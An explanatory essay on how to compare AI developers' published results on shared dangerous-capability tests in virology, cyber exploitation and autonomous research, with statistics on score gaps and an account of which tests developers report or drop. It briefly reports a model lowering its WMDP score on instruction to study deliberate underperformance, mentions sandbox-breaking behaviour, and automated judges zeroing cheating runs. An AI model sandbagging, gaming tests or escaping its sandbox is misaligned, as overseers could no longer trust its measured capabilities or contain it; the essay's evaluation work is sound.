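# Comparing AI developers' results on shared tests of dangerous capabilities

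## Safety reports, shared tests and why they are compared

A model report describes how an AI developer tested a new model and what it did about the risks it found. Developers usually publish one when they release the model, and call it a system card, model card or safety card. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) use "model report" for all of these in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their proposed standard for such documents. They note that developers cite the test results to support important claims about how risky a model is.

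These documents can be long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the company's flagship model in September, covers refusals of harmful requests, resistance to prompts designed to defeat those refusals, protections for users under 18, and the model's tendency to go beyond its instructions. It also gives the results of dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model can do things that would help cause severe harm. These tests mainly cover biology, cyber attacks and autonomous work.

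In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introductory guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm, so an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. He cites a study in which non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol as people with only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work itself. A high test score is therefore evidence about one obstacle, and others may still prevent harm.

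### What the tests ask a model to do

In biology, the best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test, written by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each of its 322 multiple-response questions describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the questions often rely on practical know-how, and that SecureBio meant the answers to be impossible to find online.

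Cyber tests often require the model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed code, the later fix, a short description and ordinary development tools. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit for making the target run whatever code the attacker chooses.

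For autonomous work, the model has to complete a long piece of research or engineering alone. In PostTrainBench Lite it gets a small language model, one high-end graphics processor, internet access and five hours, and it must make the small model better at a stated task. It chooses the training data and the method itself. The score is

(new result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result),

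cut off at 0 and 1, where the reference is a version of the small model already tuned to follow instructions. An automated judge gives zero to any run that it classifies as cheating, for example by training on the test's own questions.

A shared public test has a published method and results from more than one developer, even if some or all of its questions are private. Many dangerous-capability tests do not meet this definition. For instance, OpenAI tests its models on 41 bugs from its own research experiments, but no competitor has published a score on them.

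### From a score to a decision

Developers interpret these scores under written policies called safety frameworks. These center on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and some form of autonomous replication or automated AI research. A later edition lists twelve developers with such policies.

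OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. In cyber security, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

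No question set measures any of that directly. Developers use stand-ins, and for each one they may name an indicative threshold, a score they treat as a sign that the model may have reached a risk level. The virology test shows the steps:

1. SecureBio gave the test to 36 expert virologists, who averaged 22.1%. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%.
2. OpenAI rounded that second figure to 31% and adopted it as its indicative threshold, as an estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score.
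3. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. It also passed two of the other three biology tests that OpenAI ties to the High level.
4. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology. It kept the safeguards for that level and added none for Critical, because the model passed none of the four tests tied to the Critical level.
5. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards across all risk areas and made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership judged them sufficient for launch.

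Deciding what test results mean takes a good deal of judgement. OpenAI considers two of the three High tests that Astra passed to be at or near the end of their useful life. It also says that thresholds for its three newest biology tests were difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Developers sometimes act before they have a clear result. Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not clearly rule out the risk, and Ho and Berg thought the decision largely justified on the evidence available. OpenAI used similar reasoning in August 2026, when preliminary cyber results for the then-unreleased Astra were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. It confirmed the Critical rating at launch.

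Developers also interpret their own frameworks and can rewrite them. Fortune (2026) described a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first model to reach High in cyber security. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had left out safeguards the framework required. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not demonstrated. A year earlier, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had dropped a rule against releasing any model above "medium risk" and had said it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again by August 2026. The forum analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the 2025 version contains almost nothing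 about the tests themselves. Outsiders have to look in the model report to learn what a rating is based on.

### Why a developer might prefer a low score

Developers want high scores on most benchmarks because they help sell the model, but a high score on a dangerous-capability test can lead to restrictions. When OpenAI released Astra, it kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2, arrived in November with even tighter limits. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits hamper some legitimate security research and make the new models less useful than Astra for permitted cyber work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Restrictions can also begin well before release. During Astra's development, OpenAI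 paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet the stricter controls.

The developer who would bear these costs also chooses, runs and marks the tests, and writes up the results. Ho and Berg argue that this gives AI companies a reason to underreport biological capabilities or test for them inadequately, and that readers might trust third-party tests more. McCaslin and colleagues cite precedents in other industries, where Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Those cases are not evidence about AI developers. A closer parallel is that AI companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to do well on a general benchmark, or compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. McCaslin and colleagues are concerned that similar practices could arise in safety testing in the future, but they had not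 found any.

Developers do not always have an incentive to report low scores, because some tests now serve as both sales evidence and risk evidence. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by presenting a perfect score on ExploitBench as a selling point, alongside the model's results in mathematics. Further down, it gives the same score in its discussion of the Critical cyber rating, and a table compares it with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Similarly, The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better* reported that Anthropic cited results from CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, as a sign of the model's growing value in cyber security.

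In biology, by contrast, the tables in OpenAI's announcement include several tests of life science and health, but not the virology test. If commercial pressure affects results at all, it should push scores fairly clearly down in biology and in both directions in cyber security. Yet some of OpenAI's choices raise scores even in biology. On a 60-question test of practical know-how, Astra answered correctly 63.33% of the time, below the indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a success, which raised the figure to 90%.

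### Comparing developers on the same test

A reader with only one model report can't easily tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a weak test run. If several developers report the same public test, readers should be able to see when one of them does something unusual, such as allowing fewer attempts or leaving out a group of questions. Ho and Berg describe benchmarks, by which they mean automatically graded question sets, as the only kind of biological test that outsiders can easily compare in numbers across companies and over time.

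Comparing developers' results is meant to detect reporting bias, a systematic skew in what a developer reports or how it measured it. Results can also be inconsistent for random or harmless reasons, and this is common. For example, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test nearly three weeks after launch because it had misconfigured the original run. The more of these explanations that can be ruled out, the more strongly a gap between two developers' results suggests bias.

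Differences between developers' results would be much easier to interpret if every developer used the same reference condition, a fixed set of tasks, settings and scoring rules for all models. Developers mostly choose their own, and their results can differ for five reasons.

Coverage is the choice of which tests to report. In mid-2025, Ho and Berg could find no information from four of eight companies on whether they had tested for biological risk. Companies can also have defensible reasons for leaving tests out. OpenAI retired two older cyber tests with Astra because they no longer distinguished between strong models, which left no new OpenAI results to compare on those tests.

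Elicitation is everything a tester does to draw out a model's best performance, including the prompts, tools, reasoning effort and time allowed. Much of it depends on the harness, the software that runs the model through the test, gives it tools and manages its context. It also depends on whether the tester used a safeguards-off model, a version without refusal training or content filters. The frameworks that METR compared call for tests that bring out a model's full capabilities. Under-elicitation is testing that leaves a score below what the model could achieve, and it can be unintentional. When OpenAI had Astra attack a real browser with up to 64 subordinate agents, it first succeeded after 29 hours, so testers who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

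Scoring rules can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same. One common measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The treatment of refusals also affects scores. Astra scored 55.78% on the virology test, or 63.11% if refusals count as correct. SecureBio, which excludes refused questions, measured 57.8% on a pre-release version of Astra.

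How alarming a result looks depends partly on the human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same test. Astra's virology score is about two and a half times the average expert's, but only 1.8 times the 31% that OpenAI uses as its threshold. OpenAI took its baselines for two other biology tests from groups of 19 and 12 scientists, which are small samples for estimating what an expert in the top fifth would score.

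The last source of divergence is the difficulty of the test. A test is saturated when strong models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried, and OpenAI suspected that some of the older flaws in the test had appeared in the model's training data. It therefore built a second version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. The opposite problem is a floor effect, where scores are so close to the minimum that real differences do not show. On a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, Astra scored 0.0% and the older model 7.6%, which is weak evidence that the older model was better at biology.

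## What a gap between two developers' scores can show

OpenAI's launch table puts GPT-6 Astra 30 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench. A reader who wants to know what such a gap means can work through five steps:

1. Choose a test that both developers report, and check that they used the same version of it.
2. Copy out each score with its conditions: the number of tasks, the attempts per task, the tools and time allowed, the treatment of refusals, and whether safeguards were on.
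3. Align the conditions. If one developer gives only a single-attempt score and the other gives both single-attempt and four-attempt scores, compare the single-attempt ones.
4. Subtract one score from the other, and work out how large a difference chance alone could produce.
5. Ask what explains the rest.

The second step often fails. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on AI benchmarks of all kinds and looked for the few basic settings needed to repeat each run. At least one of those settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. On the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

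### The parts of a reported score

It helps to write a score as a sum:

reported score = capability + elicitation effect + scoring and task effect + chance + slant

Capability is the share of all tasks like those in the test that the model would solve at its best, under one agreed scoring rule. It does not cover other kinds of task. For example, a model's success at finding errors planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it could help someone rescue a failed experiment (Batalis, 2026, *What Did We Actually Measure?*).

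The elicitation effect is how much the test setup raises or, more often, lowers a model's score. The scoring and task effect comes from the marking rules and which tasks count. Chance covers which questions happen to be in the test and how the model happens to answer them in that run.

Slant, or reporting bias, is hard to isolate because it works through the same choices as the other terms. A developer that wanted a low score might set a short time limit, or run the test several times and publish the lowest result. Another might set the same limit to save money. To avoid double counting, the elicitation and scoring terms here include only choices that the developer made without regard to the result.

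### Why one score from each developer is not enough

The gap between two developers' scores is the sum of five unknown differences. Suppose developer A reports 60% and developer B reports 50%. A's model may be 10 points better. The models may instead be equally capable, and a poor harness may have lowered B's score by 10 points. Or B's model may be 5 points better, and B's testing may have lowered its score by 15 points. All three explanations fit the published scores. Equal scores are no easier to interpret, because a difference in testing can cancel out a difference in capability.

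Each developer normally tests its own model, so a gap between two developers' scores can reflect differences in the models, in the testing, or both. More shared tests run the same way don't separate these causes. Each test brings its own unknown effects, because a harness that works well for virology questions may work badly for browser exploits. Averaging over many tests reduces random error but doesn't remove consistent differences in how the developers test.

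If both developers use the same tasks and marking rules, the effects of tasks and scoring largely cancel out when their scores are compared. Elicitation may still differ, even with identical software, if the software suits one model better than the other.

### Data that can separate the terms

It helps if someone else runs the same test on the same model. The model's capability is then the same in both runs, so any gap between the scores must come from elicitation, scoring, chance or bias. Second results like these are rare, apart from the independent re-runs that some organisations carry out. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in their collection.

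Still better would be for both developers to test both models, which gives four scores. If A is simply a stricter tester than B, both models score lower in A's hands. If A gets less out of its own model than B does, while B gets less out of its own model than A does, general strictness cannot be the reason. The size of that pattern is

(A's model tested by A − A's model tested by B) − (B's model tested by A − B's model tested by B).

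If each developer scores its own model 5 points lower than its rival does, the two differences add up to −10 points. This would not prove that either developer scored its own model low on purpose, because a developer's harness might happen to suit the rival's model better.

A developer can also run one model under several settings. On SRE-Bench, for example, allowing four attempts instead of one added 11.2 points to Astra's score. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for both a launch candidate and a safeguards-off version of Astra's predecessor, and the difference between their scores measures how much refusals and filters lower the score. Readers can use such figures to adjust a rival's score, but only roughly. A model that solves 88% of tasks at the first attempt can gain at most 12 points from further attempts, while one that solves 40% might gain far more.

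With results for each question, a reader can drop the questions that one developer left out, mark both sets of answers by the same rule, and estimate much more precisely how much of the gap could be due to chance. These results are little help in detecting under-elicitation, because a wrong answer looks the same in the data whether the model lacked the ability or ran out of time.

Even with all of this information, a reader can tell how much a testing choice changed the score, but not why the developer made that choice. Evidence that a developer slants its testing has to come from the pattern of its choices across many results.

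### How large a gap chance can produce

Chance is the one term that a reader can estimate from published figures alone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score on the whole pool. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it is

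√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. With 350 questions and a score of 50%, this gives √(0.25/350) = 0.027, or 2.7 points.

A difference between two independent scores contains both errors, so its standard error is √(2.7² + 2.7²), or about 3.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% level, 7.4 points. Two equally capable models would show a larger gap than that only about one time in twenty. The same calculation for other test sizes gives:

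| Size of test | Score | Standard error (points) | Gap needed at the 95% level (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions | 50% | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 350 questions | 50% | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 322 questions (the virology test) | 56% | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 34 tasks | 80% | 6.9 | 19.0 |
| 10 tasks | 50% | 15.8 | 43.8 |

In SecureBio's evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the virology test without OpenAI's Codex harness, and a pre-release version of Astra scored 57.8%. Even if every setting matched, these scores alone would not show that the newer model knows more virology.

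A test can also miss a real difference. If two models truly differed by 7.4 points, a 350-question test would show a significant gap only about half the time. Miller calculates that, under assumptions he considers reasonable, a test needs about 970 questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five. He recommends that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, but few dangerous-capability tests have close to that many.

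The formula also gives ranges that are too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests for which they knew the true score. With 100 questions, the standard 95% range contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. At a score of 100%, the formula wrongly gives an error of zero. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which remains sensible for scores near 0% or 100%. For a model that solves 27 of 34 tasks, it runs from about 63% to 90%. For Astra's perfect score on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, it runs from 91% to 100%. Opus 5 scored 70%, and its interval reaches only to about 82%, so chance is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap. Differences in elicitation could explain it, and so could Astra's training data, which is suspected of containing some of the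 flaws.

All of these figures assume that the tasks are independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this assumption with school mathematics problems, many of which were variants of a single template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. Related tasks carry less information because a model that solves one will probably solve the others. The effect was weaker in coding, where 40 tasks from two software projects were worth about 26 tasks chosen at random. Every flaw in ExploitBench is in the same JavaScript engine, so the test may measure skill at attacking that engine quite well, but it is closer to a single example than to 41 as a measure of skill at attacking software in general.

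### Comparing answers to the same questions

The 7.4-point figure treats the two developers' scores as if they came from different sets of questions. When both models answer the same questions, a paired comparison is sharper. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, so both scores rise or fall together depending on how many of those the test happens to contain. Taking the difference question by question cancels this shared luck. Formally, the variance of the difference is

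Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the covariance is positive when the models tend to find the same questions difficult. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the gap needed on 350 questions falls from 7.4 points to 5.2.

A paired comparison needs item-level results because the covariance can't be calculated from two percentages alone. Suppose model A answers 175 of 350 questions correctly and model B answers 193, a gap of 5.1 points. B may have solved everything that A solved and 18 more. Chance would almost never produce 18 disagreements that all favour the same model. But the scores would be the same if the models disagreed on 150 questions, with B right on 84 of them and A on 66. Chance could easily produce that split even if each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model.

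Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score. Readers without results for each question can therefore estimate roughly how large a gap must be. A gap of about 5 points on a shared test of 350 questions, or about 13 points on 34 tasks, is probably more than noise. But Wang's data came from general benchmarks with right and wrong answers, so this rule may not hold for long autonomous tasks. He recommends that leaderboard operators release results for each question, ideally with several answers per question.

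When the same model is run twice on the same questions, pairing the results removes all the variation from the choice of questions and leaves only variation in the answers. If difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two runs of a 350-question test with one answer per question can still differ by about 6 points at the 95% level. The 2-point gap between OpenAI's and SecureBio's virology scores for Astra is well within that range. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, also notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Reuel and colleagues found that scores diverged beyond a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups of results from several organisations. Their threshold doesn't account for sampling error, which alone may explain some of those disagreements.

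Comparing more than two developers creates more chances for error. Five developers make ten pairs, and if their models were equally capable, comparing every pair at the 95% level would produce an average of 0.5 false alarms. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the paired method to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

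### Repeated attempts on a small test

A tester with only a few tasks may run each one many times and average the results. Miller's formula for the variance of the resulting score shows how far this helps:

(variance between questions + variance between answers / K) / n,

where K is the number of attempts at each question. Repeats shrink the second part and leave the first untouched. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, two attempts reduce the total variance by a third and four attempts by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. On 350 questions, unlimited attempts would lower the required gap from 7.4 points to 4.3. For the test with 34 tasks, the spread of difficulty that Wang found to fit benchmark results well implies a fall from 19 points to about 13. Only more tasks, or a paired comparison, can lower it further.

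Whether this remaining error matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, which presents the US standards agency's statistical guidance on AI testing, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the exact questions but not on the wider set. The exact questions are enough to check whether a developer's figure is reproducible, but a claim that one model is more dangerous than another requires comparing accuracy on the wider set.

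Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on ten long cyber attack scenarios, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27%. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once. With one attempt per scenario and without pairing results by scenario, scores at these levels would have to differ by about 41 points to be statistically distinguishable, and these differ by 32. Repeated attempts and pairing both lower that threshold, so the gap may well exceed it, depending on how the results vary from one scenario to the next.

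Adding tasks may not help much either when an automated judge marks the answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores that AI judges had given on fixed scales, and found that judges differ in which systems they favour. With a single judge, adding questions does not reduce this error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small in his examples because they left out variation from sources such as the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Repeated runs can also mislead. In Anand's experiment, the judges at first looked perfectly consistent because the service that handled the requests returned stored copies of earlier answers for 99.8% of the repeats.

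## Which tests each developer reports and which it leaves out

A reader can compare two developers only on tests that both report, and there are few of those. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, summarised the dangerous-capability testing that eight developers had described in their safety documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI named specific tests. Meta wrote that it had tested whether its model could help attackers, but did not name the tests. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud mentioned no biological or cyber tests.

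The table below covers ten tests. Three of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, CyberGym and ExploitBench, have come up already. The others are:

- **ProtocolQA**, from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Each question describes a published laboratory protocol with an error added and the failed result, and the model has to say how to fix it. It is one part of a larger set called LAB-Bench.
- **WMDP**, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber security.
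- **BioLP-bench**, in which the model looks for mistakes in laboratory protocols.
- **The AAV capsid test**, from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives measurements for 5,000 variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy and predicts how well 1,100 others will package.
- **Cybench**, a set of practice break-ins in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text.
- **CVE-Bench**, in which the model attacks web applications that have publicly catalogued flaws.
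- **ExploitGym**, a set of 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 engine and the Linux kernel. The model earns credit only for an attack that runs code on the target.

"Score" means the developer gave numerical results, "named" means it named the test without giving a number, and a dash means the test is absent. The 2025 columns follow the Institute's summary and describe only the model at the head of each column, so a dash there is not evidence about later models.

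| Test | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Meta, Llama 4, and DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Score | Score | Score on a related single-choice set | Score, text only | – | 55.78% |
| ProtocolQA | Score on parts of LAB-Bench | Score, open-ended | Score | – | – | 41.36%, open-ended |
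| WMDP | – | – | Score | Score | – | 84.8%, outside the capability tests |
| BioLP-bench | – | – | – | Score | – | – |
| AAV capsid test | – | – | – | – | – | 0.528 (rank correlation) |
| Cybench | Score | – | – | Named | – | – |
| CyberGym | Score | – | – | – | – | – |
| CVE-Bench | – | – | – | – | – | Named as retired |
| ExploitBench | – | – | – | – | – | 100% |
| ExploitGym | – | – | – | – | – | Chart only |
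| Any autonomy test | Score | Score | Score | – | – | Score |

Some entries need qualification. The Institute describes xAI's cyber results as qualitative, although Cybench normally produces a percentage. OpenAI used WMDP in 2026 only to study whether Astra could deliberately underperform. When told to do so, the model lowered its score from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI's model report shows the ExploitGym result in a chart without a printed figure. The 42.4% figure appears in Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

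### How many tests two developers share

In 2025, Meta and DeepSeek had no named test in common with each other or with any of the other four developers in the table, so nine of the 15 possible pairs shared none. Of the remaining six pairs, OpenAI and xAI shared only the virology test, and the other five each shared two of the ten tests.

That count is generous, because it treats different versions of a test as the same test. xAI left out the virology questions that depend on images. Google used a single-choice set from SecureBio, the virology test's maker, where OpenAI's version requires the model to pick out every true statement. OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions so that the model has to write a short answer, which it says makes them harder. If only matching versions count, four pairs are left with one test each:

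- Anthropic and OpenAI share the virology test.
- Anthropic and Google share ProtocolQA, provided that Anthropic kept it among its LAB-Bench parts, as it had for Claude Opus 4 a few months earlier.
- Anthropic and xAI share Cybench.
- Google and xAI share WMDP.

OpenAI then has no matching test with either Google or xAI. With only one shared test, a reader can't check whether a gap appears on other tests, so can't tell whether it reflects a consistent habit of one developer or a peculiarity of that test. The biology comparisons also depend on one supplier. All four developers that named a biology test used questions from SecureBio, so any weakness in those questions would affect most of the available comparisons.

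Ho and Berg approached the same problem by counting types of evidence. They estimated in June 2025 that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These shares don't rank the developers by openness, because a developer can raise its share by leaving out the expert exercises and trials that are difficult to compare. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, so 40% would be about four benchmarks. OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models, so 50% would be two. Google DeepMind had the highest share, but Ho and Berg judged its evaluations less comprehensive than the other two developers'.

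Developers' tests also overlap least in those exercises and trials. Ho and Berg point out that nobody outside OpenAI could say how o4-mini would have performed in Anthropic's trial of whether models help people acquire bioweapons, although the two companies' models were broadly similar in ability. They found that one developer's model rarely had a result on another developer's test, except on public benchmarks that were already saturated.

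### What developers added and dropped

OpenAI and Anthropic now report more of the same cyber security tests. In 2025 OpenAI reported results for GPT-5 from hacking challenges, a simulated network with five scenarios and an outside assessment, while Anthropic reported Cybench, CyberGym and two sets of tests developed with partners. They had no public cyber tests in common. By September 2026 OpenAI had adopted the public benchmarks ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SRE-Bench and SEC-bench Pro, the last of which is a set of 183 flaws in two browsers' JavaScript engines. The same month, Anthropic reported ExploitBench and ExploitGym for Claude Mythos 5.1, its strongest cyber model at the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous Mythos model also includes the virology test, so the two companies now share at least three of the ten tests.

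OpenAI used CVE-Bench only briefly. The test is not in the Institute's list for GPT-5, and OpenAI retired it with Astra about 13 months later. When a test is used for so short a time, a rival has perhaps one or two releases in which to report a matching score.

Anthropic has since added its own test, CVE Rediscovery, which measures how many of 1,829 previously published flaws a model can find again. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the November release came with results showing that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the flaws and Claude Opus 5.5, with safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. With that many flaws, the 8.3-point gap is far larger than sampling error. But both models are Anthropic's, so the results don't show how either would rank against an OpenAI model.

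OpenAI has moved towards private data in its biology tests. It replaced two of its tests for the Critical level with three that use unpublished laboratory measurements, in which the model predicts how mutations change a human protein, which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, and how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve. It kept the AAV capsid test, on which Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529, against an indicative threshold of 0.600. Unpublished measurements protect well against contamination, because the answers can't have been in a model's training data. However, a competitor can't report the same test unless the scientists who own the data agree.

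The trend continued with GPT-6.2 in November. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) picked out the biology tests he had not seen before. Bio-Probe, an internal OpenAI test, uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, and the model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. EUREKA-Bench, also internal, measures whether the model can invent new methods for computational biology. In a third test, by the outside group Sequitur Research, the model runs a simulated laboratory. The first two tests are exploratory. Sequitur's has no indicative threshold yet, so OpenAI has no fixed way to turn its result into a risk level. The AI newsletter thezvi noted that the model's results on the tests for the High level had fallen slightly. A rival's score on the same tests would help show whether the model or the testing had changed.

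Anthropic's newest biological evidence is hard to compare for a different reason. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic had teams of experts work on research problems with the model, and graders then estimated how long the same work would have taken without it. They estimated 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. This test is arguably closer to real misuse than a question set, because the experts have to produce a plan and outsiders judge whether it is feasible. But the figure depends on the experts, the problem and the graders, so another developer would have to reproduce all three to report a comparable number.

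Google's reports have become longer. According to the newsletter thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September 2026, has a 14-page model card and a 217-page report on safety and security. Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching its first thresholds for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The newsletter's author still found many scores that he had no way to interpret, so the added length does not necessarily make more of Google's results comparable with other developers'.

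xAI shows that a developer can fill a gap quickly. Ho and Berg could find no biological testing by xAI in June 2025. Its model card for Grok 4, dated August of that year, reports WMDP, BioLP-bench and the text part of the virology test. OpenAI had moved the other way a few months before: Ho and Berg noticed that the biological section for o3 and o4-mini was substantially shorter than the ones for earlier models.

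### Omissions that came with a reason

Developers do sometimes explain why they left a test out. Most of the known cases come from OpenAI's report on Astra, and one from the Institute's summary of Google's testing:

| Omitted test | Developer | Stated reason | Final score for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench and an internal set of hacking challenges | OpenAI | Saturated | None |
| VulnLMP, an earlier cyber evaluation | OpenAI | Newer automated tests and expert assessments replaced it | None |
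| Protein-binding prediction | OpenAI | Several limitations, including the name of an environment variable, which gave away how many candidates were right | 0.0% |
| DNA design | OpenAI | It relied on another model's predictions instead of laboratory results | 11.27% |
| Separate chemical tests | OpenAI | Biological threats are potentially more severe | None |
| Two tasks from RE-Bench, an AI research test | Google DeepMind | Security concerns about internet access | None |

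A developer's stated reason for dropping a test is much easier to check if it publishes a final score. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the protein-binding test and on DNA design, where Sol had scored 13.7%. Both of Astra's scores were far below the indicative thresholds of 30% and 90%. A company that wanted to appear safe would have had good reason to keep these two tests, so dropping them is weak evidence that OpenAI was reporting selectively. OpenAI also says it was working on the replacements before it began testing Astra. If so, Astra's scores can't have prompted the change.

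The explanation for omitting CVE-Bench is plausible but harder to verify. OpenAI had used the test to judge whether a model reached the High level in cyber security, and it already treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so testing a stronger model would have added little. Astra also received the highest cyber rating the framework allows, so leaving out a high score could hardly have concealed the danger. But without a final figure, outsiders can't see how close the model came to the maximum score, and a rival that still reports CVE-Bench has no current OpenAI result to compare with its own.

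OpenAI does not explain why its capability assessment for Astra leaves out Cybench, CyberGym and BioLP-bench. That is normal, since there are hundreds of public tests and no developer explains each one it never adopted. An unexplained omission matters more when the developer has used the test before. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on a simulated network, but that test is neither among Astra's cyber tests nor among those OpenAI says it retired with Astra. OpenAI may have explained the removal when reporting on an earlier model, but a reader of the Astra report would not know that the test had existed.

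### Why the reasons are hard to tell apart

Five reasons could explain most omissions: the test is saturated, it has little to do with the developer's own thresholds, its results are too sensitive to publish, it costs too much to run, or the result was unwelcome. Readers usually can't tell from the public record which reason applies, because a missing score doesn't show whether the developer ran the test.

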